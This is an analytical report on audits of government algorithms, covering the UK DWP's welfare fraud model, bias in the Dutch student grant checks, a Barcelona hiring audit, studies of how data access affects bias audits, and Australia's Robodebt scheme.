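Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, found that 53% of the high-impact algorithms in the register had no impact assessment. Some of these may have been assessed but have incomplete entries. In the passport photo entry, the field for impact assessments is blank, although the identity office told the auditors in 2022 that it had completed one on privacy. An auditor would have to ask for the document to find out whether an assessment was done.

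Many of the registered systems belong to municipalities, while the national audit office's work on algorithms has covered central government and related bodies. The office could approve the file comparison that produces a welfare signal, but the municipality decides whether to investigate the person or stop their payments.

Local and regional authorities use most of the public sector's AI systems, according to the Dutch data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024). The regulator concluded that the conditions for adequate democratic control were not sufficiently in place. Elected councils are supposed to oversee these systems with help from audit offices, ombudsmen and the media, but all of them have limited capacity and expertise. Some local auditors have investigated algorithms despite these limits. Rotterdam's audit office did so in 2021 and warned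 of biased results in the search for welfare fraud. The national auditors cited that warning as one of their reasons for examining the nine algorithms.

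## United Kingdom: a welfare fraud model and the yearly audit of accounts

People who apply for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. The advance is a loan of up to the amount they expect to receive in that payment. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to check these requests for fraud before paying them. The National Audit Office, which must audit the department's accounts every year, has described the model in several reports but has relied on the department's own analysis for evidence of bias.

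The department trained the model on earlier requests and their outcomes. For each new request, the model uses data from the Universal Credit claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. UK equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the model uses only one of them, age, because it can affect the size of the advance. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

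If the score is below a threshold and no other fraud check blocks the payment, the department typically pays the advance the same day. If the score is above the threshold, the department withholds payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. The applicant has to find more evidence, and the caseworker approves or declines the advance. A refused applicant can ask again, and the department decides their Universal Credit claim separately.

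Caseworkers do not see the score or know that the model sent them the case. They also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, which should make them less likely to assume fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions also uses random samples to measure the model's performance. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as randomly chosen ones, but does not give the underlying rates. If one random request in 100 were fraudulent, about three in 100 flagged requests would be, and the rest would come from honest people.

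### How the accounts led auditors to the model

The head of the National Audit Office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, must obtain reasonable assurance each year that the department spent its money as Parliament intended. A benefit payment fails this test if the person was not entitled to it or the amount was wrong. In 2025–26 the department overpaid an estimated £9.7 billion, or 6.0% of benefit spending outside the State Pension. The auditors' usual threshold for a serious level of error is 1%. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) therefore gives a qualified opinion on the spending, which means it formally records an exception. This was the 38th consecutive year in which the opinion was qualified.

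This record keeps the department's fraud controls under scrutiny, whereas most AI audits in other countries depended on an auditor choosing the topic. Advances had already caused concern. In 2020 the auditors reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the first year and a half of the online service (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The model was part of the department's response.

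The yearly audit includes checks of individual cases. The department estimates fraud and error from random samples. For the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2025), the auditors tested how the department had classified some underpayments and disagreed with some of its judgements, though not enough to change the totals materially. But an audit of payments is poorly suited to finding bias in a fraud model, because the accounts show a correct payment even if an honest applicant had to send extra documents and got the full advance a day late.

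### What the auditors reported each year

A legal charity believed the auditors' July 2022 report was the first confirmation that the department used machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud. The department had refused many earlier requests for details, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. The Independent reported that the department had first run the model on advances already in payment and planned to try it on new requests next.

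A year later, the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2023) explained how the model worked and warned of an inherent risk that such software would pick out vulnerable people or protected groups. It credited the department with tight governance, but found that the department had limited ability to test for unfairness because claimants often skipped the optional questions about themselves and not all the relevant data had been moved onto its fraud analytics platform.

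Before launch, the department tested its fraud analytics for effects by age, gender and pregnancy. The results were largely inconclusive but showed some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants. The department expected some bias towards people over 25, because fraudsters tend to claim to be over 25 to get a higher payment. That might explain a difference between people aged 24 and 26, but it would not explain the difference the department's later analysis found between people aged 40 and 60.

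The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2024) gave the model one paragraph. The department had carried out a new fairness analysis but kept the results secret to avoid helping fraudsters. The report repeated the department's assurance that the results gave no cause for concern, and it made no new recommendations.

The July 2025 report did not discuss the model but announced a separate study of overpayments, published that October. By then the department had published a fairness analysis, from which the auditors concluded that the model was over-referring older claimants and non-UK nationals. They added that a referral is a burden even for people who eventually get their advance. The auditors had read unpublished documents and interviewed officials and outside groups, but the methods they listed did not include a bias test of their own. They did not recommend one either, though they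 told the department to manage the risk of harm to claimants.

The study also put the model's savings at £4.4 million over three years. The department could not tell the auditors what the model had cost, because it does not separate that from its other spending on data analytics. Trendall reported that the department later told MPs that caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 of the flagged requests over three years. That is roughly £630 saved per rejection. The department says that its wider controls have prevented much more fraud than the model has caught directly.

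The auditors compared outcomes more closely for a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, in which staff recheck existing Universal Credit claims. Software selects the claims using simple rules or at random. The National Audit Office reported that in 2024–25 staff found errors in 20% of these claims, compared with 24% in the random sample the department uses for its fraud statistics. The department replied that the two figures are hard to compare because errors as small as 10p count in the random sample, while reviewers look for larger ones. This may well explain the gap. Applying the same minimum error to both sets of claims would show whether the rules find errors more often than random selection does.

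In July 2026 the auditors again wrote nothing about the model. They were considering a threshold above 1% for fraud and error, on the grounds that the current benefits system cannot realistically get below that level. The yearly audit will continue whatever they decide, but if the department's spending eventually passes it, auditors will have one less reason to examine the department's fraud controls closely.

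### The department's fairness analysis

The department did its own fairness analysis in early 2024 and published only the conclusion that there were no immediate concerns. The Public Law Project then obtained an 11-page analysis, apparently the same one, under freedom of information law. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

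In July 2025 the department published a fuller analysis, covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It calculated two ratios to compare each group with a comparison group, one for how often the model flagged requests and one for how often a flag led to a refusal. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the department called a disparity notable if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Comparison group | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag led to refusal | Department's reading |
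|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
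| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The figure of 49.24 is large but concerns only 0.1% of requests, from people who qualify through a younger partner or are moving from an older benefit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more important. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, yet caseworkers were much less likely to refuse their flagged requests.

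A flag was about as reliable for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so the evidence that the model misjudges non-UK nationals is weaker. Honest non-UK applicants are still more likely to be delayed. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals and caseworkers refuse 20 of those flagged. By the department's ratios, the model would flag 227 of every 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, and caseworkers would refuse 44. The model would then have held up 80 acceptable requests from UK nationals and 183 from non-UK nationals.

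The department's interpretation of the result for couples is harder to defend. It called the result good because both ratios were below 1, but a flag on a couple's request was only about a quarter as likely to lead to refusal as a flag on a single person's. By that measure, the model was less reliable for couples than for people aged 55 to 65, whose result the department did treat as a problem.

Age was the only protected characteristic the department could test. The department requires usable answers to its equality questions from at least 70% of a group, and too few flagged claimants had given them. The rule is sensible because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer, but it left race, sex, religion and five other characteristics untested. These included gender and pregnancy, which the department had examined before launch. The department also could not test combinations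 of protected characteristics. An auditor could survey a random sample of flagged claimants and follow up with those who did not reply.

### Whether a human decision answers the finding

The department concluded that the model raised minimal concern of discrimination and that continuing to use it was reasonable. It called the caseworker's decision "the ultimate safeguard" but promised to retrain the model because of the disparities by age and nationality.

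This safeguard is stronger than many. A caseworker who has no score to defer to is more likely to judge the evidence independently, and can stop a wrong flag from becoming a wrong refusal. But by then the applicant has already had to wait and find documents. The department found a median delay of one day for flagged requests that caseworkers approved, the same as for other fraud checks. That may be minor for most people, but a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and even a short delay can matter to someone who needs money for food.

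The department also uses caseworkers' decisions to judge the model, counting every refusal of a flagged request as a correct referral. If a caseworker wrongly refused an honest person who could not find a document, the refusal would count as a success for the model. The outcomes go back into the model's training data, so a consistent mistake by caseworkers could teach the model to flag more people like that applicant.

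An outcome audit could check this. Auditors could take 300 of the roughly 7,000 refusals, the same sample size as in the housing example, and have experienced staff decide each case again without knowing the original result. They could also use the department's random sample, which auditors of many other systems lack, to look for fraud the model missed.

One other watchdog, the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens living in the UK after Brexit, has examined the model. It visited the department and saw confidential information showing that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. It closed its inquiry in August 2026 without further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Leaving nationality out does not prevent unequal results, because other details of a claim may be related to it. The published ratio covers all non-UK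 nationals, so EU citizens might be less affected, but the IMA published no separate figure for them. The IMA was also reassured by the National Audit Office's work, although the auditors had relied on the department's analysis.

### The transparency standard and Parliament's committee

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the UK's format for publishing how public bodies use algorithms. Ministers introduced it in 2021, and the government made it mandatory for departments in February 2024, though not by law. By April 2026 the public collection held 125 records, including 12 from DWP. All but nine of the 125 had been published since the start of 2025.

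These figures do not give a coverage rate, because there is no reliable total of the tools that should have a record. Canada's register is longer, but it includes many systems still in development. In October 2025 the auditors counted one deployed machine learning model at DWP and four in development or testing. The department published a record for the deployed model only after the model had been running for three and a half years.

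That record, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, appeared on 16 December 2025. It describes the model's purpose and the caseworker's role, but the department withheld 17 fields, saying the information could help criminals. The withheld fields include how often the department uses the model, how complete the training data are and which version is running. Secrecy about the features that raise a score is easy to justify, but it is less obvious how knowing the number of referrals would help a fraudster. Outsiders need that number to work out how many honest people the model affects. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people can challenge a refused freedom of information request but have no equivalent route for a field withheld from a transparency record.

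The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, has pressed the department for years. In 2023 officials told the committee that fraud detection AI in development was showing bias against some claimants, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*. That December the committee asked the department to consider how machine learning affected legitimate claims and particular groups.

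In January 2025, the Public Accounts Committee said in *DWP Customer Service and Accounts 2023-24* (2025) that it remained concerned about protected groups and vulnerable claimants, and asked to see the 2024 results. According to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*, the MPs drew on the charity's evidence when they concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department briefed committee members privately in June and published its new analysis in July.

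The committee can question officials and publish their answers, which gives it some influence over what the department discloses. The department planned to describe the model's retraining in an effectiveness assessment. Its permanent secretary wrote to the committee about that assessment on 10 July 2026, and the committee published the letter in September (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026).

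## Dutch student grants and a public employment agency: outsiders given the data

Dutch students who live away from their parents can apply for a grant toward the cost. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the Dutch education agency, used a short set of rules to help choose which recipients to check for misuse. In 2024 an outside auditor, to which DUO had given its records, showed that DUO had checked students whose families came from outside Europe far more often than others. Barcelona's public employment agency also opened its records to outsiders, and an audit of five years of its decisions appeared in August 2026.

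### How DUO scored a student

The risk profile was a points table with no machine learning. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the next two, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points ranged from 5 to 120 and were highest for young students registered close to their parents. The adjustment added at most 30 points for certain mismatches between the ages in DUO's and the municipality's records, combined with how long the student had lived away from home.

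A 21-year-old who lived 8 km from her parents and needed no adjustment got 55 points. If she attended university, her score was 0.8 × 55 = 44, which DUO classed as medium risk. If she took a low-level vocational course, her score was 1.2 × 55 = 66, which was high risk because it was above DUO's threshold of 60.

A DUO employee then went down each region's list in order of score and followed work instructions to choose by hand whom to check. The list also showed names, addresses and dates of birth. Inspectors from outside the agency visited the chosen students' homes, and DUO decided whether each student had misused the grant. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to the legal information service DataGuidance.

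The rules grew out of a pilot with local fraud investigators. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first of the nonprofit's two reports on the case, traces the criteria to the experience and common sense of staff. DUO refined the weights in 2010 using data on 934 students, but had no record of how it assembled the control group. As with the Dutch police's crime forecasts, any imbalance in earlier checks could have carried over into the weights.

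### Who examined the checks, and with what data

In 2023 journalists from Investico, NOS op 3 and a higher education news agency asked lawyers about the students they had represented in misuse cases against DUO. Of these 376 students, 367 (97.6%) had a migration background. People who hire a lawyer are not a representative sample of everyone DUO checked, but the share was high enough to warrant investigation. The education minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the signals were very worrying and that he had immediately announced an independent external investigation.

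The ministry hired the consultancy PwC, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit. As the clients, the ministry and DUO presumably paid for the work. Both reports went to parliament on 1 March 2024, along with DUO's internal investigation, *Intern Onderzoek CUB* (2024).

PwC did not have data on individual students' origins, so it used migration statistics by postcode. It could not establish with full certainty that DUO had treated like cases alike. Algorithm Audit considered the postcode method too weak and left the question of origin open. It had DUO's scores and selections for 2014 and 2019, the results of two random samples and more than 125 documents. From these it found that staff had selected students who lived near their parents much more often than the scores would predict. In 2014, students in the closest distance category had 3.7 times the average score but 8.3 times the average chance of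 a home visit. This was probably because staff had work instructions to look for students living near their parents, which the score already took into account.

Algorithm Audit depended on its client, DUO, for evidence. It could not verify that it had received every relevant document, and in February 2024 it learned that DUO's data team had included records from the wrong years. DUO also commented on two drafts.

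The missing data arrived on 6 May 2024. According to an education ministry note, *Overleg CBS-onderzoek in vervolg op de CUB* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), Statistics Netherlands had linked its own records on migration background to DUO's records at DUO's request. Algorithm Audit published its analysis the same month.

The Dutch data protection authority later also examined the case and ruled that DUO had broken EU data protection law, because it had distinguished between students without an objective justification and so had no valid legal basis for processing their data. Holstege and colleagues, several of them from Algorithm Audit, then used the case to test a method for detecting bias without data on origin. A grant from the Dutch SIDN Fund supported their initial research.

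### What the linked records showed

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) is the outcome audit. It covers all 248,650 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014 and about 50,000 who received it on the same date in 2019, plus students who objected to a decision in 2014, 2019, 2021 or 2022. Because the auditors had data on whole populations, the main figures are counts with no sampling error.

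Statistics Netherlands knew where the students and their parents were born. Students had a non-European migration background if they or a parent had been born outside Europe. The auditors asked for counts for 1,401 groups, such as vocational students aged 19 or 20 who lived 2 to 5 km from their parents, and never saw an individual's origin. The office rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Students whose grandparents had migrated counted as Dutch, so the audit could not detect bias against them.

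In 2014, 22% of recipients had a non-European background and 72% were of Dutch origin. The table shows how much more likely recipients with a non-European background were to go through each step than those of Dutch origin.

| Step in 2014 | Non-European background compared with Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Profile labelled the student high risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 times |
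| Staff selected the student, among those labelled high risk | 5.5 times |
| Staff selected the student, among those labelled low risk | 1.8 times |
| Student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

The profile did not use origin, but it labelled students with a non-European background high-risk twice as often because they were more likely to take low-level vocational courses and live near their parents. Most of the disparity came later, when staff made their selection, so an auditor who tested only the profile would have found a factor of two rather than six.

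Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, though its remit did not cover how the bias in manual selection arose. The instructions could have produced much of that bias, for example by excluding student houses from visits and directing attention to students registered with relatives.

In the last row of the table, students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be selected but only 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing, so inspectors cleared a smaller share of those they visited. Misuse may have been more common in this group, or inspectors may have judged their homes more harshly. The auditors could not tell which, because the random samples were too small to compare groups and the audit did not test the visits themselves. Either way, checking one group more often will uncover more of its misuse, while misuse in other groups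 goes unnoticed.

Between 79% and 85% of the students who objected had a non-European background, depending on the year. DUO upheld objections equally often regardless of the student's origin.

### What followed for the students

The education minister and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, two months before anyone had the figures on origin. In an internal note, *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Soepboer*, the Ministerie van OCW acknowledged that the new figures suggested a stronger distortion than PwC's work had. In answers to parliament that June, the minister, Dijkgraaf (2024), confirmed that he had told MPs in March that, according to PwC, data on origin had played no direct role in the selection. The new figures are consistent with that, since the discrimination was indirect.

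Verma and colleagues report that the government announced a €61 million compensation plan, with refunds for more than 10,000 students, an average of at most about €6,100 each. Verma and colleagues cite the case as an example of auditability done right. That description is fair for 2023 and 2024 but generous for the decade before.

Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) went further than the government, calling the profiling both racial and socio-economic discrimination. It also discussed plans to reintroduce risk profiling. Algorithm Audit had not ruled out its return, but wanted DUO to justify any new profile much better first, using a larger random sample.

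### Finding a disadvantaged group without data on origin

Few auditors can get a national statistics office to link an agency's files. Privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, and many agencies, like DUO, don't hold any. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested whether software could find the disadvantaged students from DUO's own records. The method is unsupervised, which means that nobody tells the software which groups to compare. It works as follows:

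1. The auditor chooses what to measure. Here it was whether the profile labelled a student high risk. The auditors could not use actual misuse because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students.
2. The auditor sets aside 20% of the students for a later test. All the others start in one cluster.
3. The software takes the cluster in which the measure varies most and splits it in two, putting together students who share the same categories of education, age and distance.
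4. It keeps the split if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than the original cluster's. It then returns to step 3 and stops when it can't make another acceptable split.
5. It assigns each student who was set aside to the cluster whose typical member they most resemble.
6. A statistical test compares the high-risk rate inside each cluster with the rate outside it, using only the students set aside. The test is stricter when there are more clusters, because more comparisons produce more false alarms.
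7. People examine the worst-affected cluster and decide whether the difference could be unlawful.

The second step matters because the software looks for clusters that differ. If the auditor tested them on the same students, chance differences could look like bias.

For 2014, the researchers left out 34,050 students whom the profile could not score, and the software sorted the other 214,599 into three clusters. The researchers then used the counts from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

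| Cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly vocational, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The 2019 data contained two clusters with a similar pattern. In the worse-off cluster, the profile had labelled 46% of students high risk, and an estimated 36% of the students had a non-European background.

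This is a fairly easy test for the method. The software grouped students by the same three characteristics that determined their scores, so it was almost bound to find a high-scoring cluster. Anyone reading the points table could have guessed that it would contain vocational students who lived near their parents. The important finding was the link to migration background, which still required counts from the statistics office. Without them, an auditor would have known which students to ask about, but not that so many had parents from outside Europe. The method would be more useful for a system with dozens of variables, where nobody can guess the groups from the rules. Holstege and colleagues present it as a starting point for human judgement, and the software is free to use.

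### Why nobody measured the bias for a decade

The selection criteria had been public since 2012, first in letters to parliament and later also in court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, the government's internal auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO that the criteria might be biased. But the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* reported in 2023 that DUO had ignored warnings about discrimination.

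The system was checked between 2012 and 2022 through yearly reports on effectiveness, privacy audits and reviews of misuse. DUO also checked random samples of students in 2010, 2014 and 2017, mainly to estimate how much misuse it was missing. None of these checks covered who bore the burden of the home visits. In 2019, after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, DUO examined whether its profile discriminated directly. It concluded that the profile did not, and apparently never considered indirect discrimination.

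The process worked very well by the measure DUO used, finding misuse in 38.9% of the cases it checked in 2014, against 3.6% in that year's random sample. That comparison measures the combined effect of the profile and the manual selection. The random samples covered only 387 and 293 students, and Algorithm Audit found that they did not consistently support using education or age as criteria. Only some distance categories had a clear link to misuse. Little evidence therefore supported the education factor that moved the 21-year-old from medium to high risk.

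The political climate also discouraged questions. In the University of Amsterdam interview *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), a researcher says that incidents such as the "Bulgarian fraud" affair of 2013 led to stricter controls, while officials paid too little attention to the risk of discrimination. The rules may also have escaped notice partly because they were simple.

The measurement itself would have been small. Suppose that the profile labelled 15% of students of Dutch origin and 30% of those with a non-European background high risk. By the formula in the housing example, an auditor would have needed

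*n* = 7.84 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

students in each group. DUO could not have done this alone because it did not record origin. But Statistics Netherlands was able to link the 2014 records ten years later, so the obstacle was mainly that nobody had asked it to.

### Five years of hiring decisions in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited this matching process for the auditing organisation Eticas as part of FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on discrimination in hiring. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist at Pompeu Fabra University, made the collaboration possible, and the agency cooperated throughout. The funding conditions limited the audit to bias and fairness.

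The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy (1), the agency assigns it to an analyst (2), and the analyst turns it into search terms (3). The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform (4), which returns a list of profiles (5). The analyst picks a shortlist (6), and the employer interviews and hires (7). The audit compared groups at the stages with data and noted where records were missing.

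A simple test of the totals found no statistically significant difference between women's share of registered candidates (51.5%) and their share of those hired (49.8%). The results for the shortlists were different when the audit separated them by type of job and age.

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
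| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The audit treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. This threshold comes from US hiring guidelines and has no equivalent in Spanish or EU law. Women can get half the jobs and still miss out on many of the better-paid ones. The audit found that women's profiles were matched to vacancies with a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average, and a gap remained in 15 of 20 sectors.

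Galdón-Clavell presents the simple test as what an audit of the model alone would have reported, but it doesn't test the model alone. The number of people hired also depends on the choices of analysts and employers, and nobody outside the vendor could examine TalentClue's matching. The account of the process's stages gives a better reason to test the whole process. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody records when they do. If an analyst asked only for men, the software would correctly return only men, and a test of its matching would find no fault. An audit of the whole process could find the effect on the shortlist, but it could not identify the cause without a log of searches.

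The data also lacked skills, qualifications and work experience, so the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women. Candidates aged 55 and over were missing, perhaps because someone had removed them when cleaning the data, though that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Some of the published figures conflict. The paper reports that 24% of records have no gender, but it gives more than 240,000 records each for men and women, which would account for nearly all of them. It also gives a rate of 0.077% for 242 candidates from outside the EU, which would be less than one person. The results on origin are therefore best left aside until someone has checked them.

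An audit's result also depended on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, so some of the narrowing may only reflect tougher competition for every candidate.

According to Galdón-Clavell, researchers have written a great deal about AI in public employment and welfare services but have independently evaluated comparatively few systems in use. The paper gives no count, but its examples are SyRI, a Dutch welfare fraud system that a court ruled unlawful in 2020, an Austrian algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers, and German models that were never deployed. As far as Galdón-Clavell knows, the Barcelona audit is the first independent audit to follow a public employment agency's hiring process from end to end.

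### Which data let an auditor reach the right answer

DUO's auditors worked from group counts, while Barcelona's had individual records. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how well auditors can measure a gap between two groups using different kinds of data. They trained models on two American datasets, one covering 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and the other covering the health insurance of 221,702 people in New York. They measured the racial gap in each model's predictions using complete data, then repeated the audit with smaller, noisier or incomplete data.

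| What the auditor gets | Could the auditor measure the gap correctly? |
|---|---|
| Counts of right and wrong predictions for each group, with random noise to protect privacy | Yes, unless the noise is very strong or the sample small |
| Individual records with the model's predictions | Yes, with at least about 1,000 complete records |
| Individual records without predictions, so that the auditor must build a copy of the model | Yes, but only with more data and accurate details of the model |
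| Synthetic records, which software generates to resemble the real ones | No, they usually hid the gap |

Group counts did surprisingly well. A setting called epsilon controls the strength of the noise, and a lower value gives more privacy and more noise. With 1,000 people, the results were dependable at an epsilon of 0.5 or more, and with over 5,000, at values as low as 0.05. But an auditor with only counts can't explore an unexpected pattern without asking the agency for more data. The auditors in the DUO case had to specify all 1,401 groups in advance.

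Individual records are more flexible, but small samples and missing data can more easily distort the results. In one test, the model disadvantaged Black people by 7 percentage points, yet over 10% of audits with samples of 1,000 wrongly found that it disadvantaged white people, as did 25% of audits with samples of 500. When the researchers deleted 1% of the disadvantaged group's values in the five most important variables, an average of 28% of the estimates fell outside the range that complete data had given. Leaving out one important variable could hide a large gap if the auditor had to run the model on the incomplete records.

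In the parole case, auditors who had to build their own copy of the model needed a sample about 160% larger. In 2023, the French group La Quadrature du Net similarly reconstructed a family benefits agency's fraud model and tested it on invented families.

Synthetic data performed worst. Estimates from one generator's data, PrivBayes, always indicated that the groups were treated equally, however large the real gap was. For the three generators in the researchers' summary table, at most 8% of estimates fell within the correct range when the gap was small, and fewer than 1% when it was large. An agency that offers only synthetic data may seem cooperative while making discrimination harder to find. Algorithm Audit promotes a tool that generates such data, but it used real counts for DUO.

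Auditing is easier in these simulations than in most real cases, because Zaccour and colleagues assumed that the auditor knew everyone's race and the true outcome. DUO's auditors lacked the true outcome for nearly all students, and Barcelona's auditors did not know who was best qualified for a job. The study also tested only models that give a yes-or-no answer.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms, but it does not cover public services. DUO and Barcelona Activa chose to cooperate. The Dutch government had earlier refused a technical audit of SyRI.

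## Australia: Robodebt and the paid review of automated welfare penalties

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency used an automated calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients without evidence that they owed it. The scheme's central rule was even simpler than the points table for Dutch students, and government lawyers, an ombudsman and a tribunal all examined it years before a court case ended its use. A later system that automates penalties for jobseekers did get an outside review while it was running, but the department in charge paid for the review, and the published version cited works that did not exist.

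### How averaging created debts

Robodebt used no machine learning. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income each person had declared. If the figures differed, DHS told the person to go online and explain. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. Where the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, DHS raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty. The Royal Commission into the scheme explains these steps in its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

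However, the law based each payment on what the person had actually earned in that fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. She claims benefit only while out of work, and truthfully declares no income. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (the real rules were more complicated).

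| | Actual income per fortnight | Income after averaging | Benefit paid | Benefit due, according to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | Not relevant |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$75 |

The false debt is the difference over the 13 fortnights on benefit:

13 × (A$500 − A$75) = A$5,525

With the penalty it comes to A$6,077.50, and she owes nothing. Anyone with her payslips could find the mistake with pencil and paper.

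If the employer had reported the exact half-year she worked, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each of those fortnights and nothing to the rest, and no debt would have appeared. Averaging also gave the right answer for people with a steady wage. But many people on benefits have casual or part-time work, and for them even exact dates don't help. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about the problem in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that at the time he thought "they can't possibly have done that" (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*).

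DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Before Robodebt, a mismatch led only to a review, in which a compliance officer looked at the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notices a week.

In DHS's own pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. But nobody properly evaluated the pilots before the launch. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

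### The lawyers and the Ombudsman

Several people with legal training looked at averaging before the government gave it up. The table lists the main occasions.

| When | Who examined it | What they concluded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS) | Averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
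| April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | The system's rules matched law and policy | Ministers used the report to defend the scheme |
| 2016 to 2022 | Administrative Appeals Tribunal | 431 decisions questioned averaging and about 114 accepted it | DHS dealt with the individual cases and continued |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | A draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
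| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor's office | Averaging could not establish the debt in a case before the Federal Court | DHS recalculated that debt as zero |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence | The government settled a second case |

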